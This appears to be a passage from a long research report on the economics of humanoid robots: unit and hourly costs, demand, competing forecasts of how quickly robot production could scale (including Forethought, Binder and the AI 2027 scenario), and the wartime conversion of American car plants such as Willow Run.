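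This is weak evidence against his learning rate, because companies were still building humanoids in small batches. Other figures give his estimate more support. The Chinese maker Leju cut the average price of its full-size robot by about 26% in 2025 and credited cheaper parts and better design. An official at a Chinese government institute told Gasgoo that the parts for joint modules had fallen in price by 30 to 40% within a year. Companies have also cut prices on unchanged models. Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) reports that Unitree's small R1 went from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan (about $4,400).

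A robot for paid work costs more than that. Gasgoo puts models that can do useful commercial work at 40,000 to 300,000 yuan (roughly $6,000 to $44,000) and says cheaper ones suit education and light companionship. The Chinese maker EngineAI says the cost of a humanoid that can do practical tasks has fallen below 100,000 yuan, according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026). However, its own full-size model starts at 180,000 yuan. Elon Musk expects Optimus to cost about $30,000 to make at first and $20,000 later, according to *Себестоимость Tesla Optimus планируют снизить до $20 000* (2026). So $30,000 is a reasonable price to use for a working humanoid in late 2026, though some industrial models cost several times as much.

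Consultants' projections are less optimistic. The research firm IDTechEx expects the average price of a humanoid to fall from $114,700 in 2024 to about $37,000 by 2030, according to EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*. Bain, a consultancy, expects the parts for one humanoid to fall from $40,000–50,000 to $10,000–20,000 by 2035, according to Yicai's *Humanoid Robots' Production Costs to Drop 70% Over Next Decade, Report Says*.

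AI costs have fallen too. At Todd's rate of a threefold fall each year, his $10 would drop to a little over $1 by the end of 2026. Running a robot foundation model can be even cheaper. *SUN* (2026), a paper on robot learning, assumes that a workstation graphics processor with enough memory for a model the size of π0.7 costs $0.51 an hour. A large general-purpose model that planned every movement, as Astra did, would cost much more.

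A $30,000 robot with AI at $0.51 an hour would cost about $2.80 an hour in total if Todd's other assumptions are unchanged. Forethought puts American labourers' pay at $13 to $26 an hour. A robot that could work without help, at human speed, around the clock for three years would therefore be far cheaper than an American worker, even if robot prices never fell again.

### A less favourable case

Current robots do none of those things. Suppose instead that a $30,000 robot lasts two years, works 4,000 hours a year and does half as much work per hour as a person. Maintenance again costs 33% of its price each year, and one supervisor, who costs $30 an hour, looks after five robots. The cost of one human-equivalent hour, meaning the work a person does in an hour, is

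[*P* / (*L* × *H*) + *m* × *P* / *H* + *e* + *w* / *n*] / *s*

where *P* is the price, *L* the life in years, *H* the hours worked per year, *m* the yearly maintenance as a share of the price, *e* the electricity per hour, *w* the supervisor's hourly cost, *n* the number of robots per supervisor and *s* the robot's speed relative to a person.

The hardware costs $3.75 an hour, maintenance $2.48, electricity $0.03 and supervision $6.00, for a total of $12.26. The robot takes two hours to do what a person does in one, so it costs about $24.50 to replace an hour of human work. Adding $0.51 an hour for AI would raise that cost by about $1.

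The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the less favourable case | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| No change | $24.50 |
| Maintenance costs 10% of the price a year | $21.10 |
| Robot lasts four years | $20.80 |
| Robot works 8,000 hours a year | $18.30 |
| Price falls to $10,000 | $16.20 |
| One supervisor per 20 robots | $15.50 |
| One supervisor per 100 robots | $13.10 |
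| Robot works at human speed | $12.30 |
| Robot works at a quarter of human speed | $49.00 |
| One supervisor per robot | $72.50 |

Speed matters most because a slower robot raises every other cost per human-equivalent hour of work. Halving the robot's price or halving its supervision would each save roughly $6 per hour, but the amount of supervision could change far more than the price. A robot that needs constant watching costs $72.50 per hour, while one that shares its supervisor with 99 others costs $13.10. Even if the robot and its maintenance were free, supervision would cost about $12 per hour at half speed with one supervisor for every five robots.

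Most humanoids now in factories work at less than half human speed. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen Leju robots that load parts at a Chinese bearing factory. They take 35 to 40 seconds per part, while a skilled worker takes about 15, so they work at roughly 40% of human speed. A robot that feeds cloth to sewing machines works at 20 to 30% of human speed, according to its maker in 钱江晚报's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成，但老板们已经坐不住了* (2026). Humanoids can be slow even when a person controls them. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a person remotely operated a Unitree humanoid. It succeeded every time at carrying tools and 80% of the time at painting a surface, but took much longer than someone working by hand.

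Musk says Optimus could be five times as productive as an average person. Most of that could come from longer hours, since a week has 168 hours and a normal working week has 40. A robot that never stopped would need to work only about 20% faster than a person to produce five times as much.

The number of hours a robot would work is also uncertain. The bearing factory's robots ran for about 1,000 hours in their first year. Even if each robot ran that long, a $30,000 machine would cost about $62 per human-equivalent hour on the other assumptions above. Each robot probably worked much less, because the 60,000 parts they handled represent only about 625 hours of loading across all the robots. IDTechEx expects running costs to fall below $5 an hour by about 2030 for industrial robots that are busy most of the time, but expects a much smaller advantage for those that often stand idle.

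Running a robot for more hours a year helps less if it wears out sooner. The table's 8,000-hour case assumes the robot still lasts two years, or 16,000 hours of work. Tesla is still working on the service life of Optimus, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*.

Maintenance could also be much more expensive. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for the economics of delivery robots, uses a source that puts yearly maintenance at 10 to 20% of the price for ordinary service robots and higher for humanoids that need specialist technicians. A reader replied to Todd that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, 22 times the American average. If ordinary car maintenance costs 10% of the car's price a year, maintenance at that mileage would cost 220%. For a $10,000 robot, the same rate would be about $3 an hour, nearly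 four times Todd's total hourly cost. Todd expected repair shops to become as common as garages, which would reduce the cost of flying in technicians.

These calculations can show how good a robot has to be before it is worth buying. They can't predict when robots will reach human speed or need only one supervisor per hundred robots, because those are assumptions. They also leave out accidents, insurance and the cost of adapting a workplace. The bearing factory's robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold its parts steadily. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends counting the cost of each successful task, including failed attempts, human help and a share of the training.

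A low production cost also doesn't guarantee a low price. Today's humanoid factories have more capacity than customers, and important makers depend on subsidies, according to Khaleej Times' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026). In a demand shock, demand would exceed capacity, and makers could charge as much as the work was worth. If a worker costs $30 an hour, an employer in the less favourable case could pay up to about $43,000 for a robot before a person became cheaper. If the robot worked at human speed, the limit would be about $115,000. Todd expected early profit margins of 90 to 99%. Such margins would give companies a strong reason to build factories, but employers would save little on labour until supply caught up.

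### How demand would grow with capability

Demand would probably rise in steps. Once a robot can move boxes more cheaply than a person in one warehouse, it can do so in thousands of similar ones, but it may still be useless for wiring a car. Within each kind of work, employers in high-wage countries would buy first.

Moving goods around warehouses is a likely first step, because it needs little dexterity and most mistakes do little harm. The next might be loading machines. Fixed arms can already do this in as little as 10 seconds, much faster than any humanoid, so humanoids are mainly useful to smaller factories that often change products and would have to adapt the arm each time.

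Assembly would be a bigger and harder step, since it depends on the precise contact that Astra failed at. City News Service expects it to be at least eight years before humanoids can wire, weld or paint cars. That forecast is based on how robots are developing now, and general AI might shorten the wait. In the clothing industry, demand for robots could depend heavily on their dexterity. The industry employs more than 100 million people, according to the head of the company making the cloth-feeding robot, but that robot can do only simple loading and needs different hands for different jobs.

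Households would probably adopt robots last, because every home is different and children and pets get in the way. Price matters more there than in a factory, since a household robot would stand idle for most of the day and its owners might not mind if it worked slowly while they were out. If a $30,000 robot saved a household two hours of chores a day for five years, it would cost about $8 per hour saved, before repairs and electricity. At $10,000 it would cost less than $3. A very cheap robot could therefore sell to hundreds of millions of homes, even if each home used it little.

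### Whether buyers would want a billion a year

Todd thinks demand could quickly reach about a billion robots a year, because billions of people do physical jobs and robots would eventually do them for a tenth to a hundredth of the cost in rich countries. He suggests it could later reach 10 billion a year, with several robots for every person. He separately estimates that converted car plants could make a billion. He assumes robots can replace workers, and says demand would be lower if the robots were clumsy, if regulators required them to be safer than people, or if a public backlash led to bans.

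The number of robots in use is roughly yearly sales multiplied by the number of years each robot lasts. If a billion were sold each year and each lasted three years, 3 billion would be in use. Todd's robots run all the time, so each works 8,760 hours a year, as much as 4.4 people working 2,000 hours each. At that rate, 3 billion robots would do the work of about 13 billion people.

That is far more than the manual work done today. Suppose 2 billion people do manual jobs that a robot could take over. About 460 million of Todd's robots could replace them all, and keeping that many in service would take only about 150 million new robots a year. Factories making a billion a year would build the 460 million in under six months and then have few orders except for replacements.

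For sales to stay at a billion, people would have to want about 6.6 times as much manual work as they do now, which they might if it became very cheap. Elasticity measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, a fourfold fall in price doubles the amount people buy. If the cost of an hour's work fell from $25 to $0.80, an elasticity of about 0.55 would be enough. Where work already costs only $5 an hour, the fall would be much smaller, so the elasticity would have to be about 1. Todd's billion is therefore plausible if people found many new uses for cheap labour, such as more building, mining and care. His 10 billion would require a far larger expansion of physical work.

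In the less favourable case, each robot works 4,000 hours a year at half human speed, so it replaces one person, and it lasts two years. Replacing 2 billion workers would therefore take a billion robots a year. But at $24.50 an hour, the robots would cost much more than most of the world's manual workers earn, so few employers outside rich countries would want them. They would also need about 800 million supervisors. Robots that were faster, lasted longer and worked longer hours could be cheap enough for everyone to want, but fewer would be needed to do the same work.

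Falling wages would limit demand further. People who lost jobs to robots would compete for other jobs and might accept lower pay. A robot that was cheaper than a worker paid $25 an hour might not be cheaper if that worker accepted $15. Robot makers would then have to keep cutting costs to sell to more employers.

### People directed by AI

Robots would also compete with people who follow a general AI's instructions. Shulman thought people with phones and headsets would do the physical work until there were enough robots. Forethought estimated that people directed by AI could produce about ten times today's physical output.

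The estimate multiplies three gains. Forethought thinks AI could make workers about twice as productive by watching each one through cameras and microphones and giving advice in real time. It bases this on studies in which the best workers in a firm produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one. AI could also plan production and coordinate people across whole industries. Forethought allows another factor of 3 for this, because the best-run firms are about three times as productive as average ones. Finally, it says the number of manual workers could double if office workers who lost their jobs to AI took up manual work. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10.

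The last factor is the weakest. A reader of Forethought's note objected that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so the manual workforce could not double even if every office worker switched to manual work. Tractors could free many subsistence farmers for factory work, but that would need more machinery. Many office workers might also prefer claiming unemployment benefits to working on a building site.

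The other factors have problems too. The best firms may be productive partly because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the two gains may count some of the same advantage twice. Good advice can't give someone the strength or the years of practice of a firm's best bricklayer. New workers also need tools and materials. Forethought chose a smaller gain for firms to allow for slower improvements in equipment, but a factory with twice the staff and the same machines won't make twice as much.

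Some critics think the estimate is too low. The researcher David Manheim argued that Forethought assumed a normal distribution (a bell curve) of worker productivity, and that a few workers may be many times better than the rest. Todd replied that studies generally find a normal distribution, except in elite office jobs. Even with the low ends of Forethought's ranges for workers (1.5) and firms (1.7), and a guess of 1.3 for extra manual workers, physical output would be about 3.3 times as high without any new robots.

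It would also make robots harder to sell. If AI advice doubles what a $25-an-hour worker produces, an employer pays $12.50 for work that used to take an hour. If displaced office workers then push pay down to $20, the same work costs $10. The robot in the less favourable case would cost more than that, and would still cost $12.30 if it worked at the speed of an ordinary person today. At that speed, and with only one supervisor for every 20 robots, it would cost about $7.80, which is less than the worker.

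Pay could instead rise if AI made planning and design almost free, because the people who carry out the plans could become the scarce input. Forethought considers this possible but is less sure of it if many more people take up manual work. Higher pay would make robots worth buying sooner.

People directed by AI are also available immediately. A company could give its staff headsets within weeks, while a new robot factory takes many months to build. But people need sleep and can refuse dangerous work, and their number is limited. Forethought expects their output to reach a limit, after which robots would have to meet any further demand for physical work.

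## Theoretical estimates of how fast robot production could grow

Estimates of how long industry would need to reach production of hundreds of millions of robots a year range from about one year to twenty. Forecasters base these estimates on measurable quantities, such as the weight of the world's cars, the cost of factories relative to their output, and the time a robot would take to earn back its price. Most forecasters assume that robots can already do the work.

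### Converting car plants

Todd based his estimate on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each weigh 135 billion kg. The same weight of 80 kg robots would be about 1.7 billion machines. He assumed converted plants would produce only half as much weight in robots as in cars, which gives about 0.84 billion robots a year, and rounded this to a billion. He thought production might reach that level in under five years, because car companies in the Second World War switched to planes and tanks "in a matter of years".

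He gave no evidence for the 50%, and readers soon suggested reasons to lower it. A humanoid has more motors and joints than a car, and people would still want cars. If each kilogram of robot took twice as much work as he assumed and only half the plants converted, they would make about 210 million robots a year, roughly 10,000 times the world's output of humanoids in 2025. If all the plants converted at only 5% efficiency, they would make 84 million a year. So even if the weight estimate is badly wrong, the car industry is big enough to make a very large number of robots. The estimate is much weaker evidence about how long the conversion would take.

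Without conversion, robot makers would have to build their own industry from a tiny base. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion is a 100,000-fold increase, or nearly 17 doublings. Todd notes that in many years Tesla more than doubled its car output. At one doubling a year, the expansion would take about 17 years. As a lower bound, he uses growth of around 30% a year, which many large companies have sustained. At that rate, the expansion would take 44 years. If AI made growth at the faster rate two to ten times quicker, as he guesses, the expansion would take two to nine years.

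### The objection about suppliers

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who soon after co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, replied with his own guesses. He thought that if people converted industry with the urgency of a world war, robot output could rise about tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. If superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person) directed everything and governments waived the usual rules, he guessed the same increase would take about one year.

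Todd's guess for people is faster than the wartime record he based it on, and he pointed out that the wartime economy hadn't managed tenfold growth for five years running. By his reading, production of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. If robot output rose tenfold in each of the first two years and then doubled every year, it would take 12 years to reach a billion.

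A reader of Todd's notes objected that the factory rarely limits production. Large car plants are surrounded by suppliers, which have their own suppliers, and a shortage of one part, such as memory chips, can shut down the whole plant. The reader thought the best comparisons for a humanoid were surgical robots and the chambers used in chip-making, which cost about $3 million each and are largely hand-built, and expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

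The comparison with $3 million machines looks too pessimistic. The reader who made it had in mind a body with 240 separate directions of movement, while current humanoids have 20 to 40 reducers and Unitree sells small humanoids for a few thousand dollars. On the other side, another reader argued that cars and humanoids share most of their basic components, and that humanoids need neither clean rooms nor the giant presses that cast car bodies.

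But the point about suppliers is a serious problem for the five-year estimate. At 20 to 40 reducers per robot, 0.84 billion robots would need 17 to 34 billion reducers a year. Car plants don't make reducers, and spare assembly space doesn't help with grinding the gears. The conversion would therefore have to include thousands of smaller firms, many of which would need new machine tools before they could start. Todd asked readers who knew about manufacturing how feasible the conversion was, and agreed that his figure for conversion efficiency needed better evidence.

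### Robots that build robots

Some robots could help make more robots by working in robot factories and the plants that supply them, or by helping to build new factories. In an ordinary industry, the products don't contribute to their own production, so a washing machine factory can double its output only if someone hires more workers and buys more equipment. A larger robot workforce could build new robots faster, so the number of robots would double at regular intervals if the technology stayed the same and materials didn't run out.

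Forethought describes a set of factories in which machines make parts for other machines, and which together can reproduce everything in the set. No single robot would need to copy itself. This feedback would add little at first, since there are plenty of people to do factory work, but it would become important once factories could no longer hire enough of them.

Forethought estimated the first doubling time in two ways. The first compares the value manufacturing adds each year with the cost of its plant and equipment. American manufacturing adds about $2.6 trillion a year (the value of its output minus the materials and parts it buys) and uses about $5.4 trillion of capital. The research note prints both figures in billions, evidently by mistake. If robots did all the work and owners spent all the added value on new plant, they could duplicate the sector's capital in 5.4 / 2.6, or about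 2.1 years. Running factories day and night would shorten this time, and replacing worn-out machines would lengthen it.

The second method uses payback time, the time a robot takes to earn back its cost. Forethought estimated this at about five months. Robots also need factories to make them, and including that cost raises the doubling time to one or two years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) makes a similar calculation. A $100,000 robot that replaces workers paid $50,000 a year and works about five times their hours would do $250,000 of work a year. After $25,000 in annual running costs, it would pay for itself in under six months. The paper also considers automated factories that can build copies of themselves in two years. If three quarters of them were doing so at any time, their number would grow by 75% every two years and double about every two and a half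 years.

Payback times depend heavily on how good the robot is. In the less favourable case from the cost calculations above, a $30,000 robot does 2,000 hours' worth of human work a year, worth $60,000 at $30 an hour. Supervision, maintenance and electricity cost about $34,000 a year. The robot therefore takes 14 months to earn back its price, and it wears out after 24 months.

A short payback would make investors eager to pay for factories, but it wouldn't shorten the 18 months a factory might take to build. Comparing output with capital is therefore the better guide to physical growth, although this comparison measures both in dollars and so doesn't show a shortage of one particular machine.

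Forethought's estimates of the initial doubling time are not entirely consistent. The main text puts it on the order of a year, while the appendix concludes that "a few years" is likely. The case for a shorter time is that people would help and existing factories could switch to making robots. Forethought also mentions that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was high, which supports an estimate of two years better than an estimate of one.

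### How learning would shorten each doubling

If robots became twice as easy to make, the same factories could produce them twice as fast, and the growth rate would double. Forethought expects this to happen after the number of robots has doubled between one and five times, based on learning curves in other industries.

That range greatly changes the time needed to go from 20,000 robots in use to a billion (15.6 doublings), as the table shows.

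| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | First doubling takes one year | First doubling takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 15.6 years | 31.2 years |
| 5 | 8.8 years | 17.7 years |
| 3 (the figure for the whole economy) | 5.8 years | 11.7 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |

The fastest cases are hard to believe. With three doublings per step and an initial doubling time of one year, the last few doublings would take about three weeks each or less, and nobody could build factories that fast with anything like today's methods. If every doubling took at least six months, the total time would rise from 5.8 years to 9.3.

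The estimates also depend on how many robots exist at the start. Forethought counts robots of every kind, including the five million industrial robots already in factories. Going from five million to a billion takes fewer than eight doublings, about half as many as going from 20,000. But most of those five million are arms fixed to one spot, which could not build a factory even with better software.

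Forethought also considered how fast robot numbers could eventually double. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days, so self-copying machines of some complexity could in principle do the same. Forethought then extended the learning curve until robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, enough for 100 trillion robots. The cautious version gives doubling times of a few days, and the most aggressive gives less than a second. The sub-second result shows that the curve is unreliable so far beyond current experience. None of these limits would affect the first decade.

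### How fast a fully automated economy could grow

Robot factories need steel, electricity, machine tools and buildings, so robots could not keep doubling for long unless those industries grew as well. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast they could all grow together. He used US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He assumed that AI and robots did all the work using 2017 production methods, and calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could make more of itself.

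The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds one obstacle after another. The doubling times below follow from its growth rates.

| Obstacles included so far | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None (robots and AI are free) | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots cost $30,000 and computing costs money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining costs more and other energy replaces fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
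| Buildings and equipment take time to install | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The last row makes the most difference. Today's economy grows slowly partly because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and extra factories would have nobody to staff them. Automation would remove the need for staff, but how much people reinvest would still depend on political and personal choices, which can't be predicted from production tables. A country in an arms race might reinvest nearly everything.

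Robots hardly limit growth in these calculations. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks, yet the economy still needs about a year to double, because most of the effort goes into buildings, machinery and metals. Robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output. In Binder's technical figures, the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1 if robots and chips cost ten times as much, so his claim that this would not slow growth significantly is too strong. The slowdown matters because robots that are slow or often idle are in effect more expensive.

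These doubling times also apply to an economy already reorganised for growth. Machinery is about 1% of American output today and would have to be 17%. In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, electricity output took about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production rose from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

Reusing existing buildings and machines saved only a few months in that model, because most of them are still in use and much of the rest is housing. That saving was in the time electricity output would take to double, and car plants can't replace power stations. Converting car plants could still matter a great deal to a small industry such as robots.

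### When automation pays for itself

Economists have studied similar growth in more abstract models. In the simplest kind, output equals the amount of capital multiplied by its productivity. If productivity is constant and owners reinvest a fixed share of output, the economy grows at a steady rate. If productivity rises even slightly as output rises, growth accelerates. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a model economy in which firms automate more tasks as they gather data. It proves that output in this model becomes infinite within a finite time, even though each new piece of data is less useful than the last. Real output can't be infinite, and the proof leaves out building times and shortages of materials, which are the main questions for robot factories. The proof therefore shows that growth could speed up, but not when.

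Someone also has to pay for the expansion. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, give a condition for when automation can finance itself:

*B* = *S* − *I*

Here *S* is the part of the income from machines and AI that their owners save. *I* is the investment needed to replace what wears out and to automate more tasks. When *B* is zero or more, automation can continue without any savings from workers' wages.

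Suppose automated firms earn $100 billion a year and their owners save 60% of it, so *S* is $60 billion. If replacing old machines costs $35 billion and automating more tasks costs $40 billion, *B* is −$15 billion, and outside savers must supply the difference. If the firms' income later grows to $150 billion and these two costs rise to a total of $80 billion, *B* is +$10 billion, and the owners' savings cover the full cost.

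Before that point, automation could shrink the savings that help pay for it, because workers who lose their jobs have less to save. This probably wouldn't delay the first robot factories. Todd's learning curve implies that the first 20 million robots would cost $320 billion, which investors who expected high profits could fund from existing savings. The loss of workers' savings could matter more when robots were replacing a large part of the workforce.

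Edhan and Hellman also find that automation can become better at funding itself even while it reduces total output, if it moves enough income from workers to the owners of machines. So a boom in robot investment alone would not prove that robots were making the economy more productive.

### Tasks that stay hard to automate

Growth would slow if some necessary work still needed people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes an economy in which thinking and physical work each contribute half. AI takes over the thinking, and the computing power behind it grows by about 22% a year. As long as physical work depends on a fixed number of people, total output grows only about half as fast as computing power.

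In the paper's example, computers can do all the thinking after about 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92. The 80-year gap comes from assuming that physical work needs ten million times as much computing as thinking. If computing power doubled every year, the 92 years would fall to about 27. The assumption about physical work also looks doubtful now that a robot model with five billion parameters can fold shirts about as well as expert teleoperators. The halved growth rate is a more useful result because it doesn't depend on how long the gap lasts.

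Binder thinks a few remaining human tasks would do little to slow growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone who used to do the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He expects that someone would have automated the last task by then.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, questioned this in a debate with Cotra in Asterisk. He, too, expects robots to do 95 to 99% of many jobs, but the remaining work is scattered, so a mine in Chile needs someone on site who can do the part the robots can't. Much of the necessary knowledge is also unwritten. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, other people might need decades to restart the factories.

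Cotra replied that AI could learn such skills by training on them, since automating them would be profitable, or by reading textbooks and experimenting. She may well be right in the long run. But in the first few years of a robot boom, a firm that needed experienced gear grinders couldn't replace them with laid-off accountants, so Binder's 20-fold allowance would be much smaller in practice.

### The AI 2027 scenario

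AI 2027, published in 2025, is a month-by-month story of how superintelligence might arrive. It describes one of the fastest robot expansions anyone has laid out in detail. In the story, the United States and China set up special economic zones in mid-2028, where AI plans production and governments waive most rules. Existing factories convert to making robots, and displaced workers build new plants while AI instructs them through phones and glasses. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month.

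If robot makers had reached 200,000 robots a year by mid-2028, twelve million a year would be a 60-fold increase in six months, or about one doubling a month. Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes indicate that this total covers all the new kinds of robot, not just humanoids, and that many of them would be closer to stationary machine tools.

They assume that conversion would go about five times faster than in the Second World War, because a million superintelligent AIs could track every shipment and tell each worker which piece to fit where. They acknowledge that no assembly lines have ever converted so quickly. As a precedent, they cite a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built a giant data centre in about a tenth of the usual time, though they take it "with a massive grain of salt". Even if the remark is accurate, that project mostly installed equipment that other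 companies already knew how to make, whereas a robot boom would need new production lines for the parts themselves.

In the scenario, the robot economy doubles in about a year after the first conversions, or less while it can still buy from the human economy. The supporting calculation compares the weight of a car factory with the weight of the cars it makes. Tesla's Shanghai plant has about 1.6 times the floor area of the Empire State Building. At the same weight per square foot, the plant would weigh about 600,000 tons. It makes 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so it would produce its own weight in under five months.

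The plant only assembles the cars, though. Other companies make the steel, batteries, chips and most of the parts, and their factories would have to double too. Forethought's comparison of output with capital includes those suppliers and gives a doubling time of about 2.1 years, roughly five times as long as for the plant alone.

The forecasters have since changed their dates for AI more than once. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports Kokotajlo's view that AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved back towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both estimated that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut his estimate to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

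In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even then, the economy roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. These changes concern when AI will arrive, and the group still expects very fast physical growth after that. The assumption that conversion could go five times faster than in wartime remains a guess.

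### Why the estimates run from one year to twenty

Some of the disagreement is about when to start counting. Kokotajlo's one year begins when superintelligence arrives. Lee's 10 to 20 years, in Asterisk, begin with a prototype that can do what a human body can and end with 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. He doubts that such a prototype is close. The machines he has in mind might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, so his estimate includes years of engineering before mass production makes sense.

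The rest comes from a few assumptions about growth. The table applies each of them to the same increase in production, from 20,000 robots a year to 100 million.

| Assumptions | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Makers first spend five years making robots durable, then output doubles every year | 17 years |
| Output doubles every year from the start | 12 years |
| Conversion raises output tenfold in each of the first two years, then it doubles every year | 8 years |
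| The same, with AI making everything five times faster | 18 months |

The assumptions about robot durability and factory conversion each change the estimate by about five years, and the assumption that AI speeds up work changes it by about six. Engineers can test how long a robot's joints last, and historians can check how quickly factories have converted. The evidence for the AI assumption is much weaker, because nobody has yet seen AI speed up a whole industry's construction fivefold.

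AI would surely save some time, because factories often wait for designs, permits, late deliveries and decisions. But specialised machinery can take more than a year to arrive, and testing a robot hand for 5,000 hours of use takes seven months even if the test runs day and night. A twofold speedup seems more plausible than a fivefold one, and would cut the eight years to four.

Learning by doing could shorten all of these times, while a shortage of one part could lengthen them. On the eight-year path, output would be 4 million robots a year after three years. This is consistent with the more detailed work of Denain and Rivière, who counted factories and parts and reached a range of 1.5 to 10 million.

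## Wartime and emergency conversions of industry

Forecasts that factories could switch to making robots within a few years rest largely on the example of the Second World War, when American car companies stopped making cars and turned to aircraft engines, tanks and bombers. Within about six months of the halt, they had moved two-thirds of their machine tools to war work. But they had been preparing since 1940, and much of their war output came from new factories that the government paid for.

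### How the car industry changed over

In May 1940 President Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 planes a year. American companies had made 5,865 in 1939, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *U.S. Production in World War II* (1996). Henry Ford said his company could make 1,000 a day.

The carmakers were slow to convert to war production. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, explains that they were enjoying their most prosperous period since 1929, while aircraft makers didn't want new competitors. No car company would convert its plants unless its rivals did. Several agreed to make aircraft engines, but mostly in new factories. In 1941 the industry's war goods were worth a quarter as much as its cars and trucks, and over half of those war goods were motor vehicles and parts, which needed little conversion.

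In May 1941 the government ordered a 20% cut in car production, to start that August. It later agreed with the industry on a cut of 43.4% over the year. The main aim was to save scarce materials, since car plants were competing with arms makers for steel.

Large-scale conversion began only after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The government stopped production of passenger cars and light trucks after 31 January 1942, and Ford's last civilian V-8 left the line on 10 February, according to The Henry Ford's *Workers Celebrate Last Ford V-8 Car Made for the Duration*. That day's issue of Victory (1942), an official bulletin, reported that the head of the War Production Board would spend the next six months on converting peacetime plants.

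By June the car industry had finished most of the conversion. About 66% of its machine tools (the lathes, drills and presses that shape metal) were making war goods. In a public debate at the start of 1941, carmakers had said they could convert only 10 to 15%. Companies that would rather keep making their usual product may greatly underestimate how much they can convert.

TIME's *Near the Top* put the industry's war output that August at $450 million, almost three times January's. That was an annual rate about 30% above the industry's best year. Car sales averaged 3.3 million a year between 1935 and 1941 but fell to 139 in 1943, according to San Jose State University. Aircraft engine production peaked in August 1944, when car companies made more than two-thirds of the engines.

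The car industry passed its peacetime record about seven months after it stopped making cars, but engine output took more than four years from Roosevelt's call to reach its peak. The seven-month figure looks especially fast because it leaves out 20 months of preparation, and because the total includes trucks and jeeps, which car companies already knew how to make. If a robot boom came without warning, industry would not have had that time to prepare.

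The official history also gives average times for plants that supplied the air force.

| Type of project | Average months to full production |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 (first acceptable plane after 18) |
| Aircraft plant switching to a different plane | 28 |
| New aircraft engine plant | 23 |
| Car engine plant converting to aircraft engines | about 23 |
| Expansion of a working aircraft plant | about 21 |

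Conversion was usually quicker than building a new factory, but it saved no time for engines, because toolmakers needed about as long to make the special machinery as builders needed to put up the factory. A car plant converting to make reducers might have the same wait for gear-grinding machines.

### Willow Run

Ford's plant at Willow Run, Michigan, was the most ambitious attempt to build aircraft the way carmakers built cars. It made the B-24 Liberator, a four-engine bomber that Consolidated Aircraft had designed and was already producing. Ford broke ground on 18 April 1941, five weeks after receiving its first contract for B-24 parts, according to the Ann Arbor District Library. Nine hundred people worked day and night to design the most important tooling. The bomber had 1,225,000 parts, and Ford needed more than 30,000 dies to stamp them, as many as eight or nine new car models would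 require.

Ford delivered its first complete bomber in September 1942, 17 months after breaking ground on the plant, but struggled to mass-produce them. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* blames much of the trouble on the government's constant design changes. Each change required slow, expensive alterations to an assembly line that Ford had planned around a fixed product. Critics called the plant "Will it Run". In September 1943, nearly two and a half years after work began, air force officials seriously suggested that the government take over its management.

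Willow Run reached full speed in 1944. That April its workers finished 453 bombers in 468 working hours, or about one an hour, three years after construction began. The official history gives a slightly lower peak of 428, in August. That year the plant produced a greater weight of airframes than any other in the country. Ford was planning for 650 bombers a month when the government cut its orders.

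Ford delivered 6,791 complete bombers, about 81% of them in the last 18 months of production. By the end of 1943, the plant had delivered about 1,300 bombers in 32 months, and an observer might have called it a failure. Low output from a new humanoid factory in its first two years would therefore be weak evidence about how many robots it could eventually make.

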